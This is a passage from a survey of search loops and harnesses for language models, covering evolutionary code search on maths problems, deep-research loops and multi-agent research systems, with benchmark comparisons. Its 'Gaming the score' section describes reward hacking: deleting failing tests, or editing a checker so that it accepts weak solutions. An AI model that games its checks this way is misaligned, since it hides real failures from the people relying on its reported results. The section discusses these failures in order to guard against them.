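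The score needs as much design as the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, to fit as many 1s as possible into a grid of 0s and 1s. No three rows and three columns may have 1s at all nine of their intersections. Each program outputs two grids. The first scores −1 if it breaks this rule. Otherwise it earns a point for each 1, with the total doubled if it ties the record and quadrupled if it beats it. The second grid may break the rule and earns up to half a point for breaking it rarely. That half point can only separate programs that tie on the first grid, but it rewards those that are getting close to a denser solution.

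In three cases, the search reached upper limits that mathematicians had already proved, which settled the exact maximum. For an 11-by-21 grid, that maximum is 116 ones. Each case cost about $15 to $30. Bhan and colleagues compared their results only with known bounds, so the study doesn't show whether independent attempts for the same money would have found the same grids.

### Two simple baselines

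*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used the same short prompts and models from the same Gemini 2.5 family.

The first baseline, independent sampling, is best-of-n with a score. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, adds them and their scores to the prompt, and generates 20 more. After ten generations it starts over. This method is a loop, but it never favors programs with higher scores.

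| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve (unknown budget) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
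| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. Each count includes two ties.

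In the circle packing task, the model writes a program that outputs the centers and radii of 26 circles. The circles must fit in a unit square without overlapping, and the goal is to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The checker tests every pair of circles for overlap, confirms that all lie inside the square, and adds up the radii. The record before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. Independent sampling reached 2.632, sequential conditioned sampling reached 2.63590, and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598. Showing the model earlier programs therefore helped on this problem, but ShinkaEvolve's archive and selection rules added at most 0.003%. Even that lead disappeared when Gideoni and colleagues counted the programs they had generated beyond the $20 limit. Such a small gain can still matter in mathematics when it sets a new record.

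All three methods did poorly on the kissing number, the most spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. They found arrangements of 402 to 438 spheres, far below even the record of 592 that stood before AlphaEvolve. Models tend to build such arrangements from scratch instead of extending known ones. Gideoni and colleagues expected iteration to help with this, but sequential conditioned sampling did no better than independent sampling.

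ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have changed a result or two in either direction. The study doesn't seem biased against it, though. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and the researchers adjusted some of its settings in its favor because it was not competitive at its defaults. The $20 budget also exceeded the roughly $12 that its developers spent on circle packing. For larger budgets, Gideoni and colleagues point to later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple search competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

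Some evolutionary systems do better than ShinkaEvolve. In Assumpção and colleagues' tests with matched budgets, their own system got the best result on six of nine problems against ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that the parts work only in combination. But sequential conditioned sampling also matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems, from a partly different set, so beating ShinkaEvolve is weak evidence that an evolutionary system's extra components are worth having.

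### Hints and the statement of the problem

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing contains expert advice. It gives the best known result, says that the circles should probably vary in size, suggests larger ones in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names a suitable optimisation package. ShinkaEvolve reached its best bound in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a minimal prompt. These samples are too small to prove much, since chance alone would produce an advantage this large for the expert prompt about one time in five.

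The same advice made both baselines worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential conditioned sampling fell from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes their own system tended to make. In an earlier version of the study, a prompt with an exact routine for computing the largest possible radii let independent sampling reach ShinkaEvolve's bound. So a comparison between methods that use different prompts may mostly measure the prompts.

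Restating the problem had a larger effect than any choice of search method. In the uncertainty inequality, the program chooses how to combine a few fixed polynomials to minimize a certain quantity. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve and all three methods lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials instead of four and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With these changes, all three methods found 0.3482 for the same $20. This improvement was about 20 times as large as the one search had achieved on the original version of the problem.

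Narrowing a problem had the opposite effect. When the researchers capped each circle's radius at 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. The search methods seem to reach about the same maximum score, and whoever writes the problem statement sets that maximum.

### Lucky harnesses

A search can also look for harnesses. A model writes candidate harnesses, the search scores them on sample tasks, and the best one goes on to a final test. Gideoni and colleagues used AIME, the school maths competition, to compare three ways of doing this: ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system called ADAS, and independent sampling of 50 harnesses. Each harness could call a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, up to ten times per question. The searches scored each candidate three times on the 30 questions from 2024, and the final test used the 2025 questions.

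All three methods produced harnesses that scored lower than a plain majority vote on the 2025 questions. The harnesses' accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the two years, while the majority vote's fell by about 5, so harder questions explain only part of the drop.

The rest of the fall is probably due to selection by luck. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of an AIME score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 runs of each question. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so with three runs it is about 2.2 points. The luckiest of 50 equally good harnesses would then appear about 5 points better than it was. This and the 5 points for harder questions roughly account for the fall. When the researchers scored the winning harnesses ten times instead of three, the harnesses' 2024 accuracies were lower than first reported,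 and ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were indistinguishable.

They recommend an evaluation cascade, which scores every candidate with a few repetitions and then scores the top fifth again with more. This costs about half as much as scoring every candidate with the full number of repetitions. They combined it with a stricter selection rule, which estimates how often one run of a candidate would beat one run of each of its rivals. With both changes, independent sampling found a harness about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. The changes improved the search, but a majority vote takes only a few lines of code and requires no search.

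### Competitions with a clock

The baselines were also tested against AIDE, a search system built for machine-learning competitions. All three had 24 hours and one graphics processor for each of ten competitions from the website Kaggle. Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE in six of the ten, and its scores would have earned at least a silver medal in five, against three for AIDE. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two.

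Feedback mattered more here than in the mathematical problems. First drafts almost never ran, because the data had details that the competition descriptions didn't mention, so Gideoni and colleagues added a step to both baselines in which the model debugs each program until it works. Sequential conditioned sampling also did better than independent sampling on seven of the ten competitions. The results support iteration but give little support to elaborate rules for choosing which program to improve.

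Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimisation problems when each method could generate 50 programs per problem. The researchers suggest that a strictly sequential search can commit too early to a poor direction, which independent samples avoid because they don't share a direction.

### When the search can read the logs

The strongest result for search over harnesses comes from Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*. Their system is a simple loop around Claude Code:

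1. For every harness it has tried, the system saves the source code, the scores and the full record of each run, including prompts, tool calls and outputs.
2. Claude Code searches these files with ordinary commands, works out why earlier harnesses failed, and writes new ones.
3. The system runs the new harnesses on a set of search tasks, saves everything, and repeats.

No rule tells Claude Code which earlier harness to start from. In one experiment, the harnesses had to help an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, classify texts such as descriptions of symptoms or criminal cases. Every method could evaluate the same number of harnesses, and the table gives the accuracy of those harnesses on the search tasks:

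| Method | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals (best-of-n) | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| OpenEvolve | 39.1% | 43.3% |
| Meta-Harness, code and scores only | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Meta-Harness, code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Meta-Harness, full records | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The loop did no better than independent proposals when it had only code and scores. It did better when Claude Code could read the raw records, but summaries of them did not help. A record can show which example misled the model, while a score shows only that the harness failed. Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical problems offer no such record, since a packing program returns only a number. That may be why search added so little there.

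The methods were matched only on number of evaluations. Claude Code also had far more to read than the others, so equal spending might have narrowed the gap.

The harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6% on held-out examples, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. Most of the gain came from the legal dataset. On nine other datasets that the search had not used, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best alternative. A second search produced a harness that looks up similar solved problems before answering olympiad questions. This harness raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, but by only 1.3 points over an ordinary keyword search.

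### Can a model build its own harness?

In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each of nine models a bare harness with a command shell and up to 20 rounds to improve it. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ran every harness, so differences in the results came from the harnesses. The nine models could see results on 160 validation tasks, and the final score came from 448 others.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the nine at improving the harness, raised the score from 29.7 to 46.3. A combination of harnesses designed by people scored 47.5, so by that measure a model on its own can do nearly as well as human specialists. But about four-fifths of the gain came from web-search tasks, where the starting harness had no web tools and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some. Default harnesses often include such tools already. On office tasks, where the starting harness's shell was enough, the gain was only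 3.2 points.

The choice of tasks also favored large gains. Huang and colleagues removed candidate tasks on which better harnesses didn't score higher, then preferred the remaining tasks that were most sensitive to the harness. Each model had a single run. GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost more than $500, while GLM-5.2, an open model, reached 43.5 for under $40.

### The same budget spent on more attempts

Neither study shows whether the money would have been better spent on the tasks themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five rounds or attempts for every method. The figures are averages over three models:

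| Method | Solved without access to the tests | Solved in at least one of five attempts, with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the solution | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Improving one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revising the harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Improving a shared harness was the worst use of the budget in both columns. Revising the solution scored 5 points higher than independent attempts when test results could show what was wrong, and 3 points lower when the model had to judge its own work.

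Later tasks could reuse a better harness at no extra cost, a benefit these columns don't show. To test this, Wang and colleagues revised the harness on 45 tasks, used ten others to choose the best version, and ran it on the remaining 34. The average pass rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

Long games gave the opposite result. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover, both methods had 2,000 actions per game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could rewrite only its notes during play, and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its instructions and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 with the fixed harness to 38.2 when it could rewrite all three. On five strategy and adventure games with a limit of 12 hours each, starting from Claude Code or Codex, the gains were smaller: 6.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.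 Wang and colleagues did not compare these results with independent attempts. However, a tool that shows what changed between two screens is useful for the rest of a game, and an independent attempt would have to start without it.

Independent attempts also waste money when they all fail for the same reason. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 5% of held-out Python bug-fixing tasks in its starting harness. Three attempts per task more than doubled the cost and solved no more tasks, because the context overflowed every time. An improved harness with the same limit of 12 turns solved 40%. However, the starting harness was unusually bad, and Codex or Claude Code would have compacted the history.

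### Gaming the score

A loop raises whatever the scoring program measures. If the owner of the payments program scored patches by the share of tests that pass, a patch that deletes the failing test would get full marks. Karpathy's loop guards against this by keeping the scoring code out of the file that the agent edits. Bhan and colleagues score an invalid grid as −1, so cheating doesn't help.

The problem is harder when the search edits a harness that includes the checker. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a new checker can raise the pass rate by accepting underspecified solutions. The search would count this as progress unless a separate checker, which it can't edit, makes the final judgement.

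### Overfitting the tasks

A search can also raise its score legitimately without finding anything that helps on other tasks. Lee and colleagues searched and reported results on the same 89 tasks from an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, where their harness scored 76.4% and the better of its two starting harnesses scored 74.7%. They checked the code for copied answers, but that check can't detect a harness that merely suits those tasks.

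Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, reran Meta-Harness on 100 coding tasks and then tested the result on a different benchmark, DeepSWE v1.1. They did the same with two other methods. *Self-Harness* (2026) accepts an edit only if it makes no measured result worse, and *RRSI* (2026) adds restraints to the search because each score is an estimate from a few noisy runs. The model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved 73.2% of the tasks in the original harness, mini-SWE-agent. The first two columns count changed outcomes as a share of all attempts:

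| Method | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Change in pass rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7% | 16.8% | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 13.3% | 13.0% | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 11.5% | 11.2% | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 13.0% | 9.7% | +3.2 |

Meta-Harness had gained 2.0 points on the tasks used in its search. On the new benchmark, it fixed about 47% of the failures and broke about 23% of the successes. From a base of 73.2%, fixing 47% of failures raises accuracy only if the harness breaks fewer than about 17% of successes. Some of these changes are noise, since rerunning the original harness would also fix some failures and break some successes.

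TransHarness, Xia and colleagues' own method, adds advice to a run only when certain conditions arise. The advice tells the model to recheck the task's requirements and doesn't prescribe a fix. The method's gain has a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to +8.8 points, so it could be zero. Harnesses that TransHarness built from 25 or 50 search tasks scored below the original harness, while those built from 75 and 100 scored above it.

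An average can hide this kind of damage. In one of Huang and colleagues' extra experiments, Qwen3.7-Max revised a harness for GLM-5.2. The overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general agent tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

How far a gain carries over seems to depend on how similar the new tasks are. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes four rounds of automatic changes to Claude Code's instructions and rules, based on three tasks about optimising computer systems. The gains carried over to other tasks of that kind and to a new model, but not to unrelated tasks.

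### Stalling early

Seven of the nine models in *Evo-Bench* stopped before using all 20 rounds, mostly because they proposed invalid code or repeated the same reasoning. Others found a good harness early and then made it worse. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest validation scores across the whole run but finished second on the held-out tasks, where the benchmark used each model's last harness instead of its best. Saving the best version is an easy fix, although the highest of 20 noisy scores is partly due to luck.

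A search that always builds on the current best-scoring design can also end too soon. *HarnessBank* (2026) says that searches collapse onto a few similar designs because of greedy search and noisy selection. It keeps a bank of different harnesses, much as the evolutionary systems keep islands. Huang and colleagues also found that the final scores of both models they tested improved when they raised the limits from 24 hours and 10 rounds to 48 hours and 20 rounds.

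## Research loops that read sources in rounds

Web research seldom gives a harness a score to improve, but a page found in one round may supply the name to search for in the next. In deep research harnesses, the model searches, reads, works out what is still missing and searches again, then writes an answer or a report. On questions whose clues depend on one another, searching in rounds finds far more than a single search. It is harder to say which way of organising the rounds is best, because most comparisons also change the tools, the number of rounds or the number of tokens used.

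### One question, round by round

BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find, includes one about an African author who died in a road accident. He had wanted to be a police officer as a child, taught at a private university from 2018, and gave an interview that year about writing stories with no sell-by date. In which years did he work as a probation officer? Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IterSynth*, show how their harness starts on it:

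1. A planning call receives the question and an empty summary. It lists the clues and writes three search queries.
2. The harness runs the queries and collects the results.
3. A second call to the same model reads the results and rewrites the summary. The summary now names the author as Ken Walibora, lists the sources that confirm his death, the interview and his work as a probation officer, and notes that the years are still missing.
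4. The harness discards the search results. The next planning call gets only the question and the summary, and can search for Walibora by name.
5. The rounds continue until a planning call returns an answer (the right one is 1988–96) or the harness reaches its limit of 50 rounds.

A system that writes reports adds a last step, in which the model drafts the text from its notes.

The older alternative is a single retrieval, in which the harness searches once using the question's own words and gives the model the results. Here, that search would have returned the author's name but not the dates, and the model could not have searched again using the name.

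ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", searches repeatedly but keeps everything in one growing transcript. Codex's basic loop works the same way. At round t the model's context is the question and every earlier action and result, (q, a_0, o_0, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}). Nothing is lost until the context window fills up, but the useful facts are mixed in with every irrelevant page the model has opened. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the transcript with (q, M_t, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}), where M_t is a report that the model rewrites in every round, so the context stays about the same size however long the research runs. IterSynth also keeps the latest results out of the planning call.

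Context resetting loses whatever the model leaves out of its summary. Wu and colleagues read through their system's wrong answers and found two recurring faults. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, the summary sometimes recorded two facts but omitted how they were related. On BrowseComp, the model sometimes copied a false claim from an authoritative-looking page into the summary, then searched for support for it in later rounds. A ReAct transcript would still contain the relation between the facts and the page that contradicted the claim, though the model might overlook them.

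Resetting also saves less money than the token counts suggest. Suppose a run has 50 rounds, each round reads 5,000 new tokens, and the notes take up 2,000 tokens. The growing transcript uses about 6.4 million input tokens and the resetting loop uses 350,000, about 18 times fewer. But at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, most of the transcript's input is repeated text billed at $0.20 per million tokens, so the transcript costs about $3.20. The resetting loop costs about twice as much, with $2.80 for input and another $4 for writing the notes 50 times.

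### What search adds by itself

Without search, models answer very few BrowseComp questions. Chen and colleagues list scores of 1.5% for GPT-4.1, 2.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.1% for o4-mini, all from 2025. OpenAI's deep research product of that year scored 51.5%. In the newest comparison, from September 2026, Wu and colleagues list scores with tools of 54.9% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, 67.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 74.9% for Kimi K2.5, an open model. Their list does not include the strongest models of late 2026.

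Search access alone does not produce this gain. Search-o1, an early open harness that let a reasoning model search while it thought, scored 2.8%, and a 72-billion-parameter model trained for web search reached 12.0%. The model also has to know what to search for next. Wu and colleagues showed this by replacing their trained 8-billion-parameter model with its untrained original in one role at a time. The average score on three benchmarks fell by 17 points when the untrained model wrote the summaries and by 41 points when it planned the searches.

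Live web search can also inflate scores, because benchmark questions, and sometimes their answers, end up on the web. In the Walibora example, the top result of the first query was a research paper about another search agent, and the paper restated the question's clues.

### Resetting the context or letting it grow

Two teams compared resetting with ReAct by changing only the prompts and the control of the loop, with no training. Chen and colleagues report that on BrowseComp their method beat ReAct by 12.7 points with OpenAI's o3 and by 19.2 points with DeepSeek-V3.1. Wu and colleagues then ran ReAct, IterResearch and IterSynth on GAIA, a Chinese version of BrowseComp, and two sets of a search benchmark called Xbench-DeepSearch. These are the average scores:

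| Model | ReAct | IterResearch | IterSynth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.6% | 63.2% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.4% | 45.2% | 47.9% |

IterSynth scores 4.5 points higher than ReAct with DeepSeek and 5.5 points higher with Opus 4.5. About half of each lead comes from resetting the context, which IterResearch also does, and the rest comes from separating planning from summarising. IterResearch gained much less here than in its developers' own tests, even with the same DeepSeek model. However, these benchmarks don't include the English BrowseComp, where it had done best.

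The four benchmarks have between 100 and 289 questions each. If each score comes from one run, the standard error of a difference between two of these averages is about three points. IterSynth's lead over ReAct is therefore suggestive, and its lead over IterResearch could easily be luck. With Opus 4.5, IterResearch beat IterSynth on GAIA, 66.0% to 61.2%, though IterSynth came first on all four benchmarks with DeepSeek.

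The loops did not have matched budgets, but IterSynth's better results don't seem to come from more searching. Wu and colleagues report 8 to 10 searches per question for IterSynth, 10 to 12 for IterResearch and more than 15 for ReAct. However, IterSynth makes two model calls in each round.

A bigger problem is the version of ReAct used as the baseline for the resetting loops. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a ReAct harness with a limit of 64,000 tokens. On 100 BrowseComp questions, 59% to 65% of the runs hit the limit before giving any answer, and the two models got only 7 and 14 questions right. That is a strong argument against stopping when the context window fills up. But many models now accept far more than 64,000 tokens, and neither team compared its loop with a default harness that compacts its history. In Belcak and colleagues' tests,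 compacting the history worked about as well as keeping all of it.

Training widens the gap. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model on the same data, one to reset its context and the other to use a single transcript. The resetting version averaged 49.1% on six benchmarks and the single-transcript version 36.5%, even though the latter had the larger window (64,000 tokens against 40,000). Wu and colleagues made the same comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model and found a gap of 11.5 points after training on example runs and 12.6 after reinforcement learning.

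The second of those figures may overstate IterSynth's advantage. Its final scores include a retry, in which the harness resamples a step once if the model's answer doesn't address the question. The retry raised the score on BrowseComp from 25.7% to 30.9%, and on the newer Xbench set from 37.0% to 46.0%. The trained ReAct model scored 41.0% on Xbench, so IterSynth beats it there only with the retry. If the ReAct model did not get the same retry, part of the gap comes from a technique that any harness could use.

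The number of rounds matters at least as much as how a harness organises them. Chen and colleagues raised their trained model's limit from 2 to 2,048 rounds, and its accuracy on 200 BrowseComp questions rose from 5.5% to 50.1%. The paper's abstract gives 3.5% and 42.5%. Most of the improvement came between 16 and 128 rounds. At the highest limit, the model stopped after 80 rounds on average. A ReAct agent with a small context window could not run that long, which is the best argument for resetting.

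### When a program keeps the notes

In IterResearch and IterSynth, the model writes its own notes and can leave things out. *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) moves most of the record-keeping into ordinary code. Its harness, H-Search, stores the search plan, the candidate documents, which of them the model has read, up to ten selected documents, and the queries already tried. It builds each prompt from this record and limits the model to reading or selecting documents after a search. After selecting, the model must judge whether the evidence is complete, and it can continue only by naming a specific gap or a new query.

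The tests used Wikipedia and measured recall, here the share of the reference documents that the system found, instead of correct answers. Three of the five benchmarks consist of multi-step questions, where one document supplies the clue to the next. The other two, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, mostly need a single fact. Every loop in this table uses the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, and the figures are averages of the published recall scores:

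| Method | Multi-step questions | Single-fact questions |
|---|---|---|
| One search, no loop | 32% | 64% |
| CoRAG loop, no training | 64% | 60% |
| FrugalRAG loop, no training | 61% | 70% |
| H-Search, no training | 77% | 75% |
| H-Search, after training | 79% | 81% |

The two older loops, CoRAG and FrugalRAG, doubled recall on multi-step questions. On single-fact questions, one did slightly worse than a single search and the other slightly better. Loops help most when the results of the first search show what to search for next.

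Across all five benchmarks, the untrained H-Search found 76.3% of the documents, against 64.7% for FrugalRAG, the better of the two older loops. Training added another 3.5 points, so by this measure the harness contributed about three times as much as the training. The same training added less than one point in FrugalRAG, so the gain from training depends on the harness.

Some of the apparent harness effect probably comes from allowing the model more reasoning and more rounds. H-Search ran with reasoning on and up to 20 rounds. Wang and colleagues also tested it with reasoning off and 8 rounds, and the untrained model then found 65.5%, about the same as FrugalRAG. Reasoning and extra rounds therefore added about 11 points, nearly all of H-Search's lead. The comparison with the two older loops is fair only if they were allowed similar amounts of both.

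Removing the structured record from H-Search cut recall from 76.3% to 46.7%, barely above the 44.8% of a single search. Removing the restrictions on the model's choices lowered recall by only 2.3 points. H-Search depends on its record, but this doesn't mean every loop needs one, since the two older loops did much better than 46.7% without one.

The gain also depends on the model. Replacing Search-R1, another search harness, with H-Search raised GLM-5.2's recall from 72.0% to 83.1%, but GPT-OSS-120B's only from 70.5% to 71.6%.

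### A 28-point swing on GAIA

The largest gap between research harnesses in a preregistered experiment comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Starace published the hypotheses and design in advance, then ran five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, three times each. The questions come from the two easier of the benchmark's three levels. The harnesses were:

- a standard ReAct loop, which came with the testing software
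- planner-actor-rater, in which one call plans, another works with tools, and a third accepts the answer or sends it back
- planner-then-executor, in which one call writes a plan without using tools and a fresh call carries it out

These are the pass rates on the 86 Level 2 questions, the harder set. An error in Anthropic's web tool ended some of the Claude runs early. Where there are two figures, the lower one counts those runs as wrong and the higher one leaves them out:

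| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70–84% | 66–82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62–74% | 60–71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43–51% | 22–24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 is between 56% and 84%. If the interrupted runs count as wrong, the gap is 14 points. The true gap is probably in between, because the error tended to occur after the harness had trimmed a long history, and long runs are more likely on hard questions. Excluding those runs would then leave an easier set of questions.

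Starace attributes the difference to the harness as a whole and does not identify a mechanism. The harnesses were meant to have identical tools, but the ReAct loop kept its original browser, which the model operates step by step. The other two had a search tool and a text editor. ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against 9 and 6 for the others, but scored lower with most models. Some of the extra calls may be clicks in the browser. Because the tools differed, the study can't separate the value of planning from the value of a better search tool.

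The planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor harnesses had the same tools, so comparing them is cleaner. Neither is better overall. Planner-then-executor was 11 points ahead with Gemini and at least 20 points behind with Haiku. A team that picks a harness based on one model's results could easily lose more than it gains if it then uses that harness with another model.

The runs also had reasoning switched off to save money, which was another departure from the plan. A separate planning call may do some of the planning that a reasoning model does before its first action, so the gaps might be smaller with reasoning on. Similarly, in the pencil puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 gained far more from a loop with extended thinking off than with it on.

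### Several agents at once

A harness can also split a question among agents that search at the same time, each in its own context. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the design behind Claude's research feature in 2025. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan to memory. It then starts several subagents with separate assignments, reads what they send back, and can start more if something is missing. When the lead agent judges the research complete, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

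A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test. Anthropic gives only this relative gain, not the underlying scores. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The subagents could split up the companies, while the single agent searched one after another and failed.

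The two systems did not have equal token budgets. Anthropic says that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as the single agent. Its engineers also say that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. In their analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. This correlation doesn't show how a single agent would have done with four times the tokens. A single agent with a full context window may have no good way to use them, which would give the multi-agent system a real advantage.

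Dividing the work can also waste money. Early versions of Anthropic's system started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. In response, Anthropic added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact and more than ten subagents for complex research.

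Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, tried to hold the budget fixed. They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. A single agent competed with four kinds of group: agents working independently, agents under a lead agent, agents debating as equals, and a mix of the last two. The scores are averages over eight or nine models, mostly from 2025:

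| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group | Lowest group reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% | 17% |

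The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news, another can read company filings and a third can study the effects on operations, and a lead agent can combine their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on earlier ones. A single agent can make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. In a group, one agent looked up the recipe and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third did anything necessary.

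Peer debate, the best arrangement, improved web research by just 3 points. Independent agents lost 11 points, but they were a weak form of best-of-n because the harness joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Anthropic's gain was 90%. The difference is probably partly because Anthropic's system does best on questions with many separate parts, while a BrowseComp question typically has one hidden answer that the agent reaches clue by clue. The extra tokens probably explain much of the remaining difference.

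Even this study did not fully match the resources each arrangement used. Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement the same maximum total number of steps, so each agent in a group had fewer, but the groups still used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. The losses on PlanCraft are more convincing because the groups did worse despite using more tokens. The gains on Finance Agent are less certain, because a single agent with as many tokens might have caught up. Anthropic's 45 security agents, for example, lost most of their apparent advantage in a like-for-like comparison.

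Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results and drew the rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The fitted model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they held back, but explained only 37% of the variation in scores. The held-back combinations came from the same six benchmarks, so this doesn't show how well the rule works on a new kind of task. Workbench is an exception to the rule, with a single-agent score of 63% and a small gain from debate. On the two coding benchmarks, each combination of language model and arrangement had only 20 tasks.

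### Short answers and long reports

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with one short answer. These are much easier to research than a request for a report, because the question lists conditions the answer must meet and the agent can stop when it meets them. Once Walibora fits the accident, the interview and the university post, the agent can be fairly sure it has the right man. A request for a report on the semiconductor shortage lists no such conditions, so the agent has to decide for itself when it has covered enough.

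A right answer is also weak evidence that the rest of the research was accurate. An agent can misread two pages, still name the right author, and get full marks on BrowseComp. In a report, those misreadings would appear in the text. A report with 100 factual claims, each 98% likely to be right, will contain two errors on average. If the errors are independent, it has only a 13% chance of containing none. A false claim that gets into the notes early, as in the BrowseComp failures, could also affect every later section.

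Document recall has a similar limit. In the multi-step tests, the trained H-Search found 79% of the reference documents, but more than half of the documents it selected were not on the reference list. A short-answer system can ignore the extra documents, but a system that writes a report has to judge which of them are worth including.

Anthropic used a model to judge the reports. It scored whether the claims matched the sources, whether the citations supported the claims, whether the report covered everything the user had asked for, how good the sources were, and whether the agent had used its tools sensibly. A single call with one prompt agreed with people better than several specialised judges did. The automated tests missed that early agents kept choosing websites written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic papers. Human testers noticed this, and Anthropic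 had to add advice on source quality to the prompts.

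## Specialised harnesses against default ones in software work

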